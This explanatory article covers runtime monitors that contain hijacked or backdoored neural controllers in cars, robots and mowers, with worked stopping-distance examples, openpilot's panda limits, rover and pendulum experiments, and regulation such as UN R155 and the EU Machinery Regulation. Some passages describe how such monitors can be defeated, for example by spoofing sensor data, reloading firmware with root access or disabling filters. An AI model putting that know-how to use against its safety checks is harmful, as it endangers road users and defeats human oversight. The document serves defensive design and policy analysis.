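An intruder who steals the right keys can get past every check on orders and updates. A runtime monitor can still limit the harm. It is a simple, separate program or circuit that blocks or replaces unsafe motion orders as the controller issues them. The monitor only needs to calculate whether the machine could still stop safely after carrying out an order, and that calculation doesn't depend on who sent the order or whether somebody tampered with the network behind it.

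### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a much simpler one that engineers can verify thoroughly stays in reserve. A decision program switches control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

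*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists quickly but that nobody can prove correct. A second program is slow but proven correct. A small checking program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if a malicious programmer wrote the fast program.

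Motion is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a particular turn of the wheel is right. Sha proposes judging the state that an order would lead to. The decision program rejects any order that might put the machine in a state the simple controller can't handle, and allows everything else, including clumsy driving.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses methods Boeing developed for the 747, which by 2008 had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the second controller can manage.

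The simple controller can be much less capable than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines with learned controllers, stresses that the two don't need equivalent functions. In a slow delivery robot, the simple controller might only apply the brakes. In a robotaxi, it would also have to keep the car in its lane while braking.

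Much of the difficulty is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares several methods. One uses a formula, worked out in advance by engineers, that predicts one step ahead. It needs very little computing power, but may trigger the switch too early if the engineers have underestimated what the simple controller can recover from. Calculating every state the machine could reach is more thorough, but may overload a small on-board computer.

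### The stopping-distance rule

For a car, the most useful rule is that it must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the time before the brakes take hold, *a* the rate at which it then slows down, and *D* the distance to the obstacle. The car covers *vt* metres before it starts to slow and *v*²/(2*a*) metres while braking, so the monitor requires

$$h = D - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a} \ge 0$$

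*h* is the distance to spare, in metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs 6.9 metres before the brakes take hold and 16.1 metres afterwards, or about 23 metres in all.

Suppose the car is travelling at that speed 30 metres from a stationary lorry, and a hijacked controller sends a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The car has 7 metres more than it needs to stop, so the monitor allows this at first. Ten times a second, it calculates what *h* would be a tenth of a second later if the car obeyed. After 0.3 seconds the car is doing 52 km/h and is 25.7 metres from the lorry, and it needs 24.7 metres to stop. Accelerating for another tenth of a second would leave it a metre short of its stopping distance. The monitor therefore blocks the command from reaching the motor and brakes.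 The car stops about a metre from the lorry, even if the controller keeps sending the command.

The guarantee holds because, at each check, the monitor brakes if the car would no longer have room to stop by the next check. The car still has enough room to stop when that braking begins.

The formula assumes that the car stops accelerating as soon as the monitor intervenes. If the motor kept accelerating the car during the half-second before the brakes took hold, the car would hit the lorry at about 16 km/h. A careful designer would increase the required distance to allow for this.

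### Control barrier functions

The monitor in this example does nothing until the last moment and then brakes hard. Engineers can make the intervention more gradual with a control barrier function, a more general way to keep a machine within safe limits. They choose a function *h* that is zero or more in every state they consider safe. They must then show that from each of those states the machine always has at least one possible order that satisfies

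$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and γ is a positive number the designer chooses. While the machine has plenty of room, *h* may shrink quickly. The allowed rate falls as *h* approaches zero, and at zero *h* may not shrink at all.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, *D* shrinks by *v* metres every second, and the speed changes at the rate *u* that the controller orders. If the brakes act immediately, with the *vt* term kept as a margin for their real delay, the condition puts a ceiling on *u*:

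$$u \le \frac{\gamma h - v}{t + v/a}$$

A safety filter lets through any order below the ceiling and reduces any order above it. The table shows what happens when a hijacked controller orders the same car to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, with γ set to 1 per second.

| Distance to lorry at 50 km/h | Metres to spare | Ceiling (m/s²) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 27 | +4.7 | Accelerates at 2, as ordered |
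| 40 m | 17 | +1.1 | Accelerates at only 1.1 |
| 30 m | 7 | −2.5 | Brakes at 2.5 |
| 23 m | 0 | −4.9 | Brakes at 4.9 |

While *h* is zero or more, the ceiling never requires braking harder than 6 metres per second squared, so a car with good brakes on a good road can always slow down fast enough to stay under it. Engineers can write similar functions for the tilt of a walking robot or the force of an arm. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how controllable a robot is by how often it satisfies such conditions and how quickly its hardware cut-offs respond.

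Near the limit, a filter may switch rapidly between intervening and not intervening, a problem engineers call chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* gives this as one reason to prefer Simplex on small computers.

### The limits in openpilot

Outsiders can't read the limits in most cars, but they can read those in openpilot, driver-assistance software with public code from the US company comma. Owners fit a small computer with cameras to an ordinary car, and a neural network helps steer the car and control its speed. *openpilot 0.10*, comma's announcement of a 2025 version, mentions about 20,000 users.

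The network's commands must pass through a separate microcontroller, the panda, to reach the CAN bus. Comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network or the computer that runs it. The panda starts up silent, according to *opendbc*, comma's guide to the code. It lets driving commands through only after the driver has switched on cruise control, and pressing the brake pedal immediately withdraws that permission.

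The panda also limits how strongly openpilot can steer. According to *Safety*, comma's current statement of its requirements, the strongest permitted steering would take 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways. The figure comes from two international standards for driver assistance. On Ford cars, the panda blocks requests to accelerate faster than 2 metres per second squared or to brake harder than 3.5.

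In 2025 comma redesigned the steering limits, starting with Teslas, so that the maximum sideways acceleration is the same at every speed. The same steering angle produces a much stronger swerve at motorway speed than in a car park, so a fixed limit on the angle would not achieve this. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the new scheme also limits how abruptly the sideways acceleration can change.

These limits give an attentive driver only a small chance to react. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side, so a hijacked network could steer it over the line in less than a second. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond and the sideways acceleration stayed constant, the car would have moved about 2.8 metres to the side.

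The panda doesn't detect obstacles either. It would let a hijacked network accelerate the car towards a stopped lorry. Five seconds at the permitted rate would take a car from 50 to 86 km/h. The driver can brake at any time. On Teslas, openpilot leaves the car's own automatic emergency braking on, and on Fords, the panda blocks messages that would disable it.

Comma argues that "doing nothing is always a safe option" for a system like openpilot, because the driver can take over whenever it stops. In a driverless car, doing nothing can cause a crash. If the steering straightened at 50 km/h on a bend with a 100-metre radius, the car would be about a metre off its path after one second. A robotaxi therefore needs a second controller that can steer, as in Simplex, as well as something that blocks bad orders.

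The panda matters more now than it used to. In earlier versions of openpilot, a hand-written program turned the network's predicted path into steering commands. Comma has since removed that step, so the steering follows the network more directly. Any fixed limits must come from the panda and from the car's own steering unit, which has limits on driver-assistance messages.

Comma tests the panda's safety code for every supported type of car, and these tests must run every line of it. *Welcome to panda*, the guide to the microcontroller, also describes tests on real boards. These tests are good evidence that the code does what comma intended, though running every line doesn't necessarily test every combination of conditions.

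The tests are much weaker evidence of safety against an intruder who tries to replace the code. According to an older version of the guide, the attached computer selects the panda's safety mode, and developers can load their own version of the panda's software. Official versions leave out some of the most permissive modes, but if an intruder with root access to the computer could load different software, the limits would no longer protect anyone. Comma's published rules for modified versions threaten to ban users from its servers, but they are aimed at hobbyists and would do little to deter a criminal.

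### A stop button that software cannot undo

A proper emergency stop lets a person beside the machine stop it without relying on software. In a typical hardwired circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button and holds a heavy power switch shut. Pressing the button breaks the current, a spring opens the switch, and the motor loses power. A broken wire also cuts the current and stops the machine. The button stays down until somebody releases it by hand, and even then the machine should wait for a separate start command.

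A software stop only sends the computer a message. The computer may have frozen, or an intruder with root access may have changed how it responds. The computer may also accept a later command to start again, as Makris says Yarbo's mower does. A hardwired stop has contacts that a person opens by hand, and a command from the backend can't close them.

Some machines are still dangerous immediately after the power is cut. Mower blades keep spinning, so they need a brake that a spring applies when the power fails. A walking robot may collapse onto the person who pressed the button. Its designer could give the computer two seconds to lower the robot to the ground, then have a hardware timer cut the power whether or not the computer has finished. A car at 50 km/h should lose drive power and apply its brakes, but its steering needs to keep working.

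### What the proof takes for granted

The proof of the stopping-distance rule assumes that the car has accurate sensors and working brakes, and that nobody has altered the monitor. If an intruder makes the car's speed appear to be 30 km/h when it is really 50, the monitor will calculate that 10 metres is enough to stop. It will then brake too late, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h.

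Stopping distance also depends on the road surface. On packed snow, where the tyres might manage only 3 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs 39 metres to stop. If the monitor were set for 6, it would start braking 23 metres from an obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 35 km/h. The monitor must therefore be set for poor grip or measure the grip as the car drives.

One remedy for unreliable sensor data is to stop the machine when the data become too uncertain. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation supervised by Sha, Crenshaw (2008) applied Simplex to a laboratory with model cars. The cars sometimes collided, and the camera system that tracked them could misjudge their locations. Crenshaw added a confidence level to each location report, and the cars stopped when confidence was too low. In trials, the improved system reported cars correctly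 at least 99% of the time.

On Ford cars, the panda similarly compares two speed readings and withdraws permission to steer if they differ by more than 2 metres per second. This should catch a faulty sensor, but an intruder who can forge messages on the CAN bus might be able to alter both readings.

Adding a second copy of the same software doesn't solve the problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies can share a design fault, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A model backdoor would likewise be present in every copy of the network.

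Sha requires three things of a Simplex design. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must keep working despite the faults that its designers have allowed for. If the backend may be hostile, meeting these conditions requires at least the following:

- **A separate processor.** An intruder with root access to the main computer should not gain control of the monitor as well. Sha's group proposed building the trusted part directly into a programmable chip, where faults in an operating system can't affect it.
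- **A separate update path.** The monitor should accept new software only with keys that the backend can't use. For a household robot, the maker could also require somebody to press a button on the machine.
- **Its own sensing.** The monitor needs at least a speed sensor and a distance sensor that connect to it directly, without passing through the learned controller.
- **Sole access to the actuators.** A monitor can't block an order that reaches the motor by another route. In a car with a classic CAN bus, this means that the brake and steering units must also reject messages from other sources.

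Because the separate update path prevents the maker from changing the monitor remotely, the maker can't quickly fix mistakes in it either. This is another reason to keep the monitor small, since a few hundred lines of well-tested code should rarely need fixing.

### Tests with hostile orders

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the design on a small wheeled rover. A neural network drove it along a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. The neural network and the monitor ran on one chip, but a hypervisor kept them apart. The neural network's side had a camera and an internet connection. The monitor's side was offline, and only it could read the laser scanner and send commands to the motors.

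The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was fairly near, and to 1 metre per second when it was nearer. If an obstacle was in the closest zone, the monitor stopped the rover, and a person had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again. The researchers checked the forward zones by ordering the rover to drive towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

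To simulate an attack, the team raised the maximum speed the network could command from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends and on part of the straight, and it reached the end of the course without an emergency stop.

This supports the design, but the attack was mild. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it might not be "a proper cyber-attack". They had made the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about 2 metres wide. They considered this safe because the network's speed commands were capped at 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that cap. Driving the rover at a side wall at 3 metres per second would have been a much harder test. Nobody tried to break through the hypervisor either.

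The same team used a neural network to balance a pendulum on a motorised arm, with a simple controller in reserve. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor scored the pendulum's state, with 0 for perfect balance and 1 for the limit of the states from which the team was confident the simple controller could recover it. The simple controller took over when the score reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. The gap between the two values prevented constant switching.

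The monitor needed to predict the pendulum's next state to give a full guarantee, because one bad command could push the pendulum past the point of recovery between checks. The team left this prediction out to save computing time and never saw a failure as a result. The omission is reasonable for accidental faults, which seldom produce the worst possible command at the worst possible moment, but an intruder could look for that command and send it deliberately.

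Some variants of Simplex are designed specifically to protect against intruders. In 2013 Sibin Mohan and colleagues described S3A, which uses a separate chip to time the control program. The chip treats abnormal timing as a sign of interference and hands control to the simple controller. In 2018 Fardin Abdi and colleagues proposed restarting the whole computer from a clean, read-only copy of its software, often enough that an intruder can't put the machine in an unrecoverable state between restarts. The intruder may get back in through the same flaw, but has to start again each time. The hypervisor on the rover can similarly shut down the network's side and restore a clean backup, although the experiments did not test this.

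The best evidence from a full-size car comes from Voros, Li and colleagues (2025), who fitted a car with a safety filter based on the edges of the lane. On a test track, a human driver played the attacker by deliberately trying to steer out of the lane. The filter left the driver in control inside the lane and intervened just enough to keep the car there, without sudden jolts. A filter like this could treat steering commands from a hijacked network the same way, because it works regardless of why a command is wrong.

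But a driver sometimes has a good reason to leave the lane, such as a child in the road. Voros and colleagues left that judgement to other software. In a hijacked car, the intruder might control that software and use it to switch the filter off.

A monitor's limits also have to be tight enough to matter. The built-in limits on the small vehicle that Nguyen and colleagues attacked rarely took effect.

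### False stops and permitted harm

A monitor that checks often will occasionally be wrong. If it makes ten checks a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a car would stop needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, there would be about 1,400 needless stops daily. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes, but each extra check delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

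An intruder could also cause stops deliberately by sending orders that the monitor has to block. Doing this across a fleet could obstruct a city's traffic. A less drastic response, such as limiting the car to 20 km/h until it finds somewhere to park, would reduce this risk but leave a compromised controller driving for longer.

*Synergistic Simplex* describes designs that share information between the learned part and the safe part, partly to avoid unnecessary interventions. This probably helps when the learned part is only mistaken. If it may be hostile, the designer has to ensure that its information can make the safe part more cautious but never less. For example, the safe part could slow the car when the learned part reports an extra obstacle, but it should never let a report of a clear road override its own sensor.

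The monitor also permits some dangerous driving. The stopping-distance rule covers only obstacles already in the road. If a child steps out 12 metres in front of a car that is obeying the rule at 50 km/h, the car will still be travelling at about 41 km/h when it reaches the child. A careful driver would have slowed down near children on the pavement, but a hijacked controller could pass them as fast as the monitor allowed.

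A monitor could enforce lower speeds near children, but it would first have to recognise them. That normally requires a neural network, which is much harder to verify than a distance calculation and could itself contain a backdoor. A fixed limit of 30 km/h in certain streets would be simpler. At that speed, the car needs about 10 metres to stop and would not reach the child. But the monitor would need a trustworthy map and a reliable way to locate the car.

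Household robots present a similar problem. According to Feng and colleagues, an international specification for robots that work beside people limits force, pressure and energy, based on what the human body can tolerate. These limits make a robot arm much less likely to crush someone. They help less if the arm is holding a kitchen knife, because a blade can cut skin with very little force.

Mowers are even harder to make safe, because their blades have to spin to cut grass. Suppose a mower moves at 0.5 metres per second and its blades take two seconds to stop. If the wheels kept turning, it would travel a metre with the blades still moving, so it would have to detect a person at least that far away. A bumper switch wired to the motors acts only on contact. It could stop the mower from climbing onto someone, but a hand under the mower's edge might not touch the bumper.

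Makers of robot mowers can reduce the danger with blades that fold back when they hit something hard, and with a switch that cuts the blade motor when somebody lifts the mower. They could also design the blades to start only if someone has pressed a button on the mower in the past hour. An intruder in the company's servers could then not start the blades of an unattended mower, but the owner could no longer have the lawn mown while away.

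## What the law requires and what inspection can establish

Few laws require a separate safety monitor like those Sha and comma designed. Most require makers to assess the risks of an attack and protect against them, but let them choose how. Carmakers in the European Union already have to show officials how they protect their servers, and makers of mowers and household robots will have similar duties there from 2027. As of mid-2026, the United States had no federal cybersecurity standard for robotaxis.

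### Regulation 155 and the carmaker's servers

The current version of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to have a certificate for the company, valid for up to three years, and an approval for each type of vehicle. To get the certificate, the company must show that it has a system for finding risks, testing defences and responding to attacks. The system must cover each type of vehicle until the last one leaves the road. The company must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

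To get a vehicle type approved, the maker must assess every threat listed in a long annex. Threats to servers include dishonest staff, break-ins over the internet, physical tampering and attacks that shut a server down. The annex also lists stolen signing keys and software altered before the update process began, as happened at SolarWinds. It has no separate entry for a poisoned neural network, although officials could reasonably treat altered weights as altered software.

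Some of these duties are much firmer than others. A vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic, but the annex only recommends that makers consider ways to detect malicious messages on the CAN bus. Makers must deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe". The text gives no number of days, so it is unclear whether Kia's 64 days would have been acceptable.

Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates and the systems for managing them, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026) from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. Makers must protect updates from tampering and show that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state.

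Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but this doesn't cover a company that buys cars to run a robotaxi service, because that company is a customer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the UK pointed out in April 2026 that an intruder in such an operator's systems could send unauthorised requests to the cars. The UK proposed that carmakers identify this risk and tell operators how to secure their workstations. GlobalAutoRegs records that amendments on remote operation were on a UN task force's agenda in September.

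Cars can also remain in use after the company that runs their servers has closed. In May 2026 Germany asked what happens to a maker's safety duties when it ceases operations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A private buyer may keep a car for 15 years, and if the maker goes bankrupt in the fifth, there may be nobody left to repair the car's software.

### Rating a forged stop order

ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, gives carmakers a method for the risk assessment. Regulation 155 does not require them to use it, but the Vehicle Certification Agency says that the two correspond closely.

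Suppose an intruder in the server sends a whole robotaxi fleet a forged order to stop immediately, and the cars obey it even on fast roads. An engineer first rates the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. A driver who runs into a stopped car at 100 km/h could die, so the safety impact is severe.

The engineer then estimates how easy the attack would be. One method in the standard gives points for five things the attacker needs, and a harder attack gets more points. The judgements below are illustrative and assume the intruder gets in through a stolen staff account.

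| What the attacker needs | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential information | 7 |
| Opportunity | Easy, since the server is always online | 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

An attack's feasibility is high at up to 13 points, medium at 14 to 19, low at 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact and medium feasibility give a risk of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

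The result depends heavily on guesses. If the confidential information had leaked onto the internet, the total would fall to 11 and the risk would rise to 5. If the engineer expected the attack to take up to six months, time alone would score 17 points, the total would reach 31, and the risk would drop to 2. Two competent engineers could easily disagree by that much about a server that nobody has tried to break into.

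Changing how the car responds to the order is a more dependable way to reduce the risk. If every car pulled over before stopping, whatever the server ordered, most injuries would probably be light and the safety impact moderate. That would lower the risk to 2, even if the server were no harder to break into.

The safety scale measures how badly an attack could injure somebody, not how many people it could injure. A forged order would rate as severe whether it went to one car or 4,000. A maker that relied on this rating alone could spend too little on preventing fleet-wide attacks.

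### What an approval establishes

An approval under Regulation 155 shows that officials checked the maker's documents, found its processes adequate, and confirmed that some of the documented defences were present on a test vehicle. Officials choose a sample of defences to test, alone or with the maker, and concentrate on the risks rated as high. The maker assigns those ratings, so an engineer who gave the forged stop order a low rating of 2 could steer the testers away from it.

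The regulation requires a test of a vehicle but does not require officials to try to break into the server. They could approve a sensible written policy on staff accounts without discovering a flaw like the one in Kia's dealer website.

Testing the server would help but could still miss a flaw. If one of a server's 400 functions lacks a permission check, a tester who tries 20 of them at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The server will also change after the test. A company that updates its server software weekly will make about 150 updates before its certificate expires. The company must tell the authority about any change that affects the certificate, and the authority then decides whether to check again.

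Inspectors can more easily notice when a basic process is missing. Makris could not find a security contact at Yarbo, and an inspector who asked for one before the mowers went on sale would have had the same trouble. Regulation 155 also requires vehicles to record data that can help investigators analyse an attack. These records could make it easier to tell a hacked car from a faulty one, if the intruder can't erase them.

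Approval does not settle whether a buyer should trust the maker itself, which was the worry behind Ruter's test of its Chinese bus.

### The US rules

The main US rule on connected cars, whose official text is eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), bans carmakers from knowingly selling cars whose connectivity or self-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on importing connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control also may not offer commercial services with self-driving cars in the United States.

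The rule covers equipment on board the car but not the company's servers. It also exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg), so it would not apply to a full-size city bus like Ruter's. Carmakers certify their own compliance, and the Commerce Department decides whether to check. The rule may keep out a maker that a foreign government could pressure, but it would not have prevented the break-ins at Tesla and Kia, which exploited ordinary mistakes in server software.

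Congress has considered broader rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill includes cybersecurity requirements (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). It advanced in the House by 12 votes to 11 in February, but one of its two sponsors withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

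Another bill deals with remote staff, whom senators had asked about at their February hearing. It would require the remote drivers and dispatchers of self-driving commercial vehicles to work in the United States, and the drivers to hold the proper licences. It would count time spent monitoring a vehicle as driving time, which would limit the length of a shift. Its only cybersecurity provision would commission a study. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May. Despite that title, the full House had not yet voted in mid-June. The bill is aimed at lorries and buses, so it would probably not stop Waymo from using assistants in the Philippines.

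The US government was also developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Regulators can already demand a recall when a flaw makes a car dangerous, but that power is most useful after someone has found it.

### New rules for self-driving cars

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, makers will have to manage a system's safety throughout its life and test the system credibly in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

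The binding version, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 and amended them in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026).

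Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal for a second version reported by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal calls for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Without them, a company and an inspector could disagree about whether the rules cover an answer from remote staff like the one that sent a Waymo car past the school bus in Austin.

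China's vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, includes technical requirements, test methods and management rules, according to Code of China's *GB 44495-2024 Technical requirements for vehicle cybersecurity* (2024). It formally took effect in January 2026, but an amendment that month limited it to types of cars, buses and lorries whose makers seek approval on or after 1 July. The July date comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide that also lists a matching standard for software updates.

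From July 2027, another Chinese standard will require self-driving systems to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Inspectors will review the maker's safety file and confirm the results with tests. This places a limit of sorts on learned behaviour, though such tests could easily miss a backdoor.

Some Chinese cities regulate remote supervision more strictly than any US bill would. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, and never fewer than one for every three. Waymo, by comparison, has one assistant on duty for every 43 cars. Shanghai also requires companies to send somebody to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. Companies should be able to do this for one breakdown, but they would need a very large staff to do it after a fleet-wide attack.

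### Mowers, robot arms and vacuum cleaners

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency. It covers robot mowers and industrial arms, while robot vacuum cleaners generally come under other EU laws. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that there is no transition period, so a mower that goes on the market before 20 January 2027 has to meet only the old rules.

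The regulation requires protection against "corruption", which means accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's software, data or connections. The testing company Nemko explains that connecting another device must not create a hazard. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives the example that a machine must not start moving unexpectedly during a cyberattack. Yarbo's mower, as Makris found it, would presumably not comply. The regulation sets the required result but lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The detailed standard meant to help with this was still a draft when Nemko described it.

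The Machinery Regulation also comes closest to setting a fixed limit on learned behaviour. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. A maker could meet the first duty with a monitor that stops a mower at the edge of the garden, but that would not protect somebody lying on the lawn. Makers may also argue that a network isn't "self-evolving" if its weights change only when the company sends an update.

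According to the European Parliament, six categories of machinery must undergo outside assessment, including some safety components that use machine learning. Makers can assess most other machines themselves. A mower whose learned controller only plans its route might therefore go on sale without any independent inspection of that controller.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader and will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to Nemko. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a network, including vacuum cleaners, but excludes cars that already need approval under EU vehicle law. It also covers the maker's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions, so it applies to a household robot's backend. Under this law, a company would find it hard to justify using one root password for its whole fleet. Most makers will still be able to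 assess their own products for compliance.

| Rule | Machines covered | Position in December 2026 | Main duty that bears on a server attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | In force | Assess and reduce threats, including those to servers |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles that receive software updates | In force | Protect updates from tampering |
| UN Regulation 185 | Self-driving vehicles | Late January 2027 at the earliest | Manage safety throughout the system's life |
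| China's GB 44495 | Cars, buses and lorries | New types since July 2026 | Pass management checks and technical tests |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | Software ban from model year 2027 | Exclude Chinese and Russian technology on board |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mowers, robot arms and other machinery | From 20 January 2027 | Prevent tampering from creating a hazard |
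| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most other connected products | In full from 11 December 2027 | Secure the product and the cloud service it needs |

### Whether stricter duties would help

In testimony to a House subcommittee, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, asked Congress to set mandatory cybersecurity standards and require independent review (Brooks, 2026). He also asked for rules on remote operation. He objected that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act relied on a "safety case", a file in which the maker argues that its vehicle is safe. He compared the safety case to a quiz that makers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

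An industry group that represents Waymo supported the act, which would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Supporters argue that self-driving cars could save lives by reducing human error. If they are right, rules that delay safe cars also do harm. Companies can also fairly object to following different rules in every state, and to detailed technical requirements that may become outdated before lawmakers revise them.

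These are good objections to a slow or rigid rulebook, but they are much weaker against testing by outsiders. A law could require an independent team to attack each company's server every year, yet let the company decide how to build it. The team could work on a copy of the server connected to a few cars on a closed track, so that passengers were not at risk. Companies would have to pay for this, which would be hardest for small robot makers.

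Authorities could also gather evidence independently of the company. The University of Minnesota's *Researchers urge ‘digital guardrails’ to protect automated vehicles from cyberattacks* describes a project led by Zhi-Li Zhang that used roadside sensors to detect unusual vehicle behaviour that might indicate an attack. A roadside camera would still show a car swerving if an intruder had falsified the car's own data. Such sensors would detect an attack only after it had begun to affect traffic.

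It is hard to measure whether approved vehicles suffer fewer break-ins than others. In 2024, Curry and Shah took over a Subaru staff account that could unlock and start cars in Japan, which applies Regulation 155. Some of those cars had presumably gone through approval, which suggests that approval does not guarantee a secure server, but this is only one case.

Comparing Europe with the United States could also mislead. Approved cars are newer on average and accept more remote commands, which gives attackers more to find. The same model may use the same servers on both continents, so work done for a European approval could protect American drivers too. A fairer test would give one team the same number of days on several makers' servers before and after approval, and count how often it managed to send a car a command.
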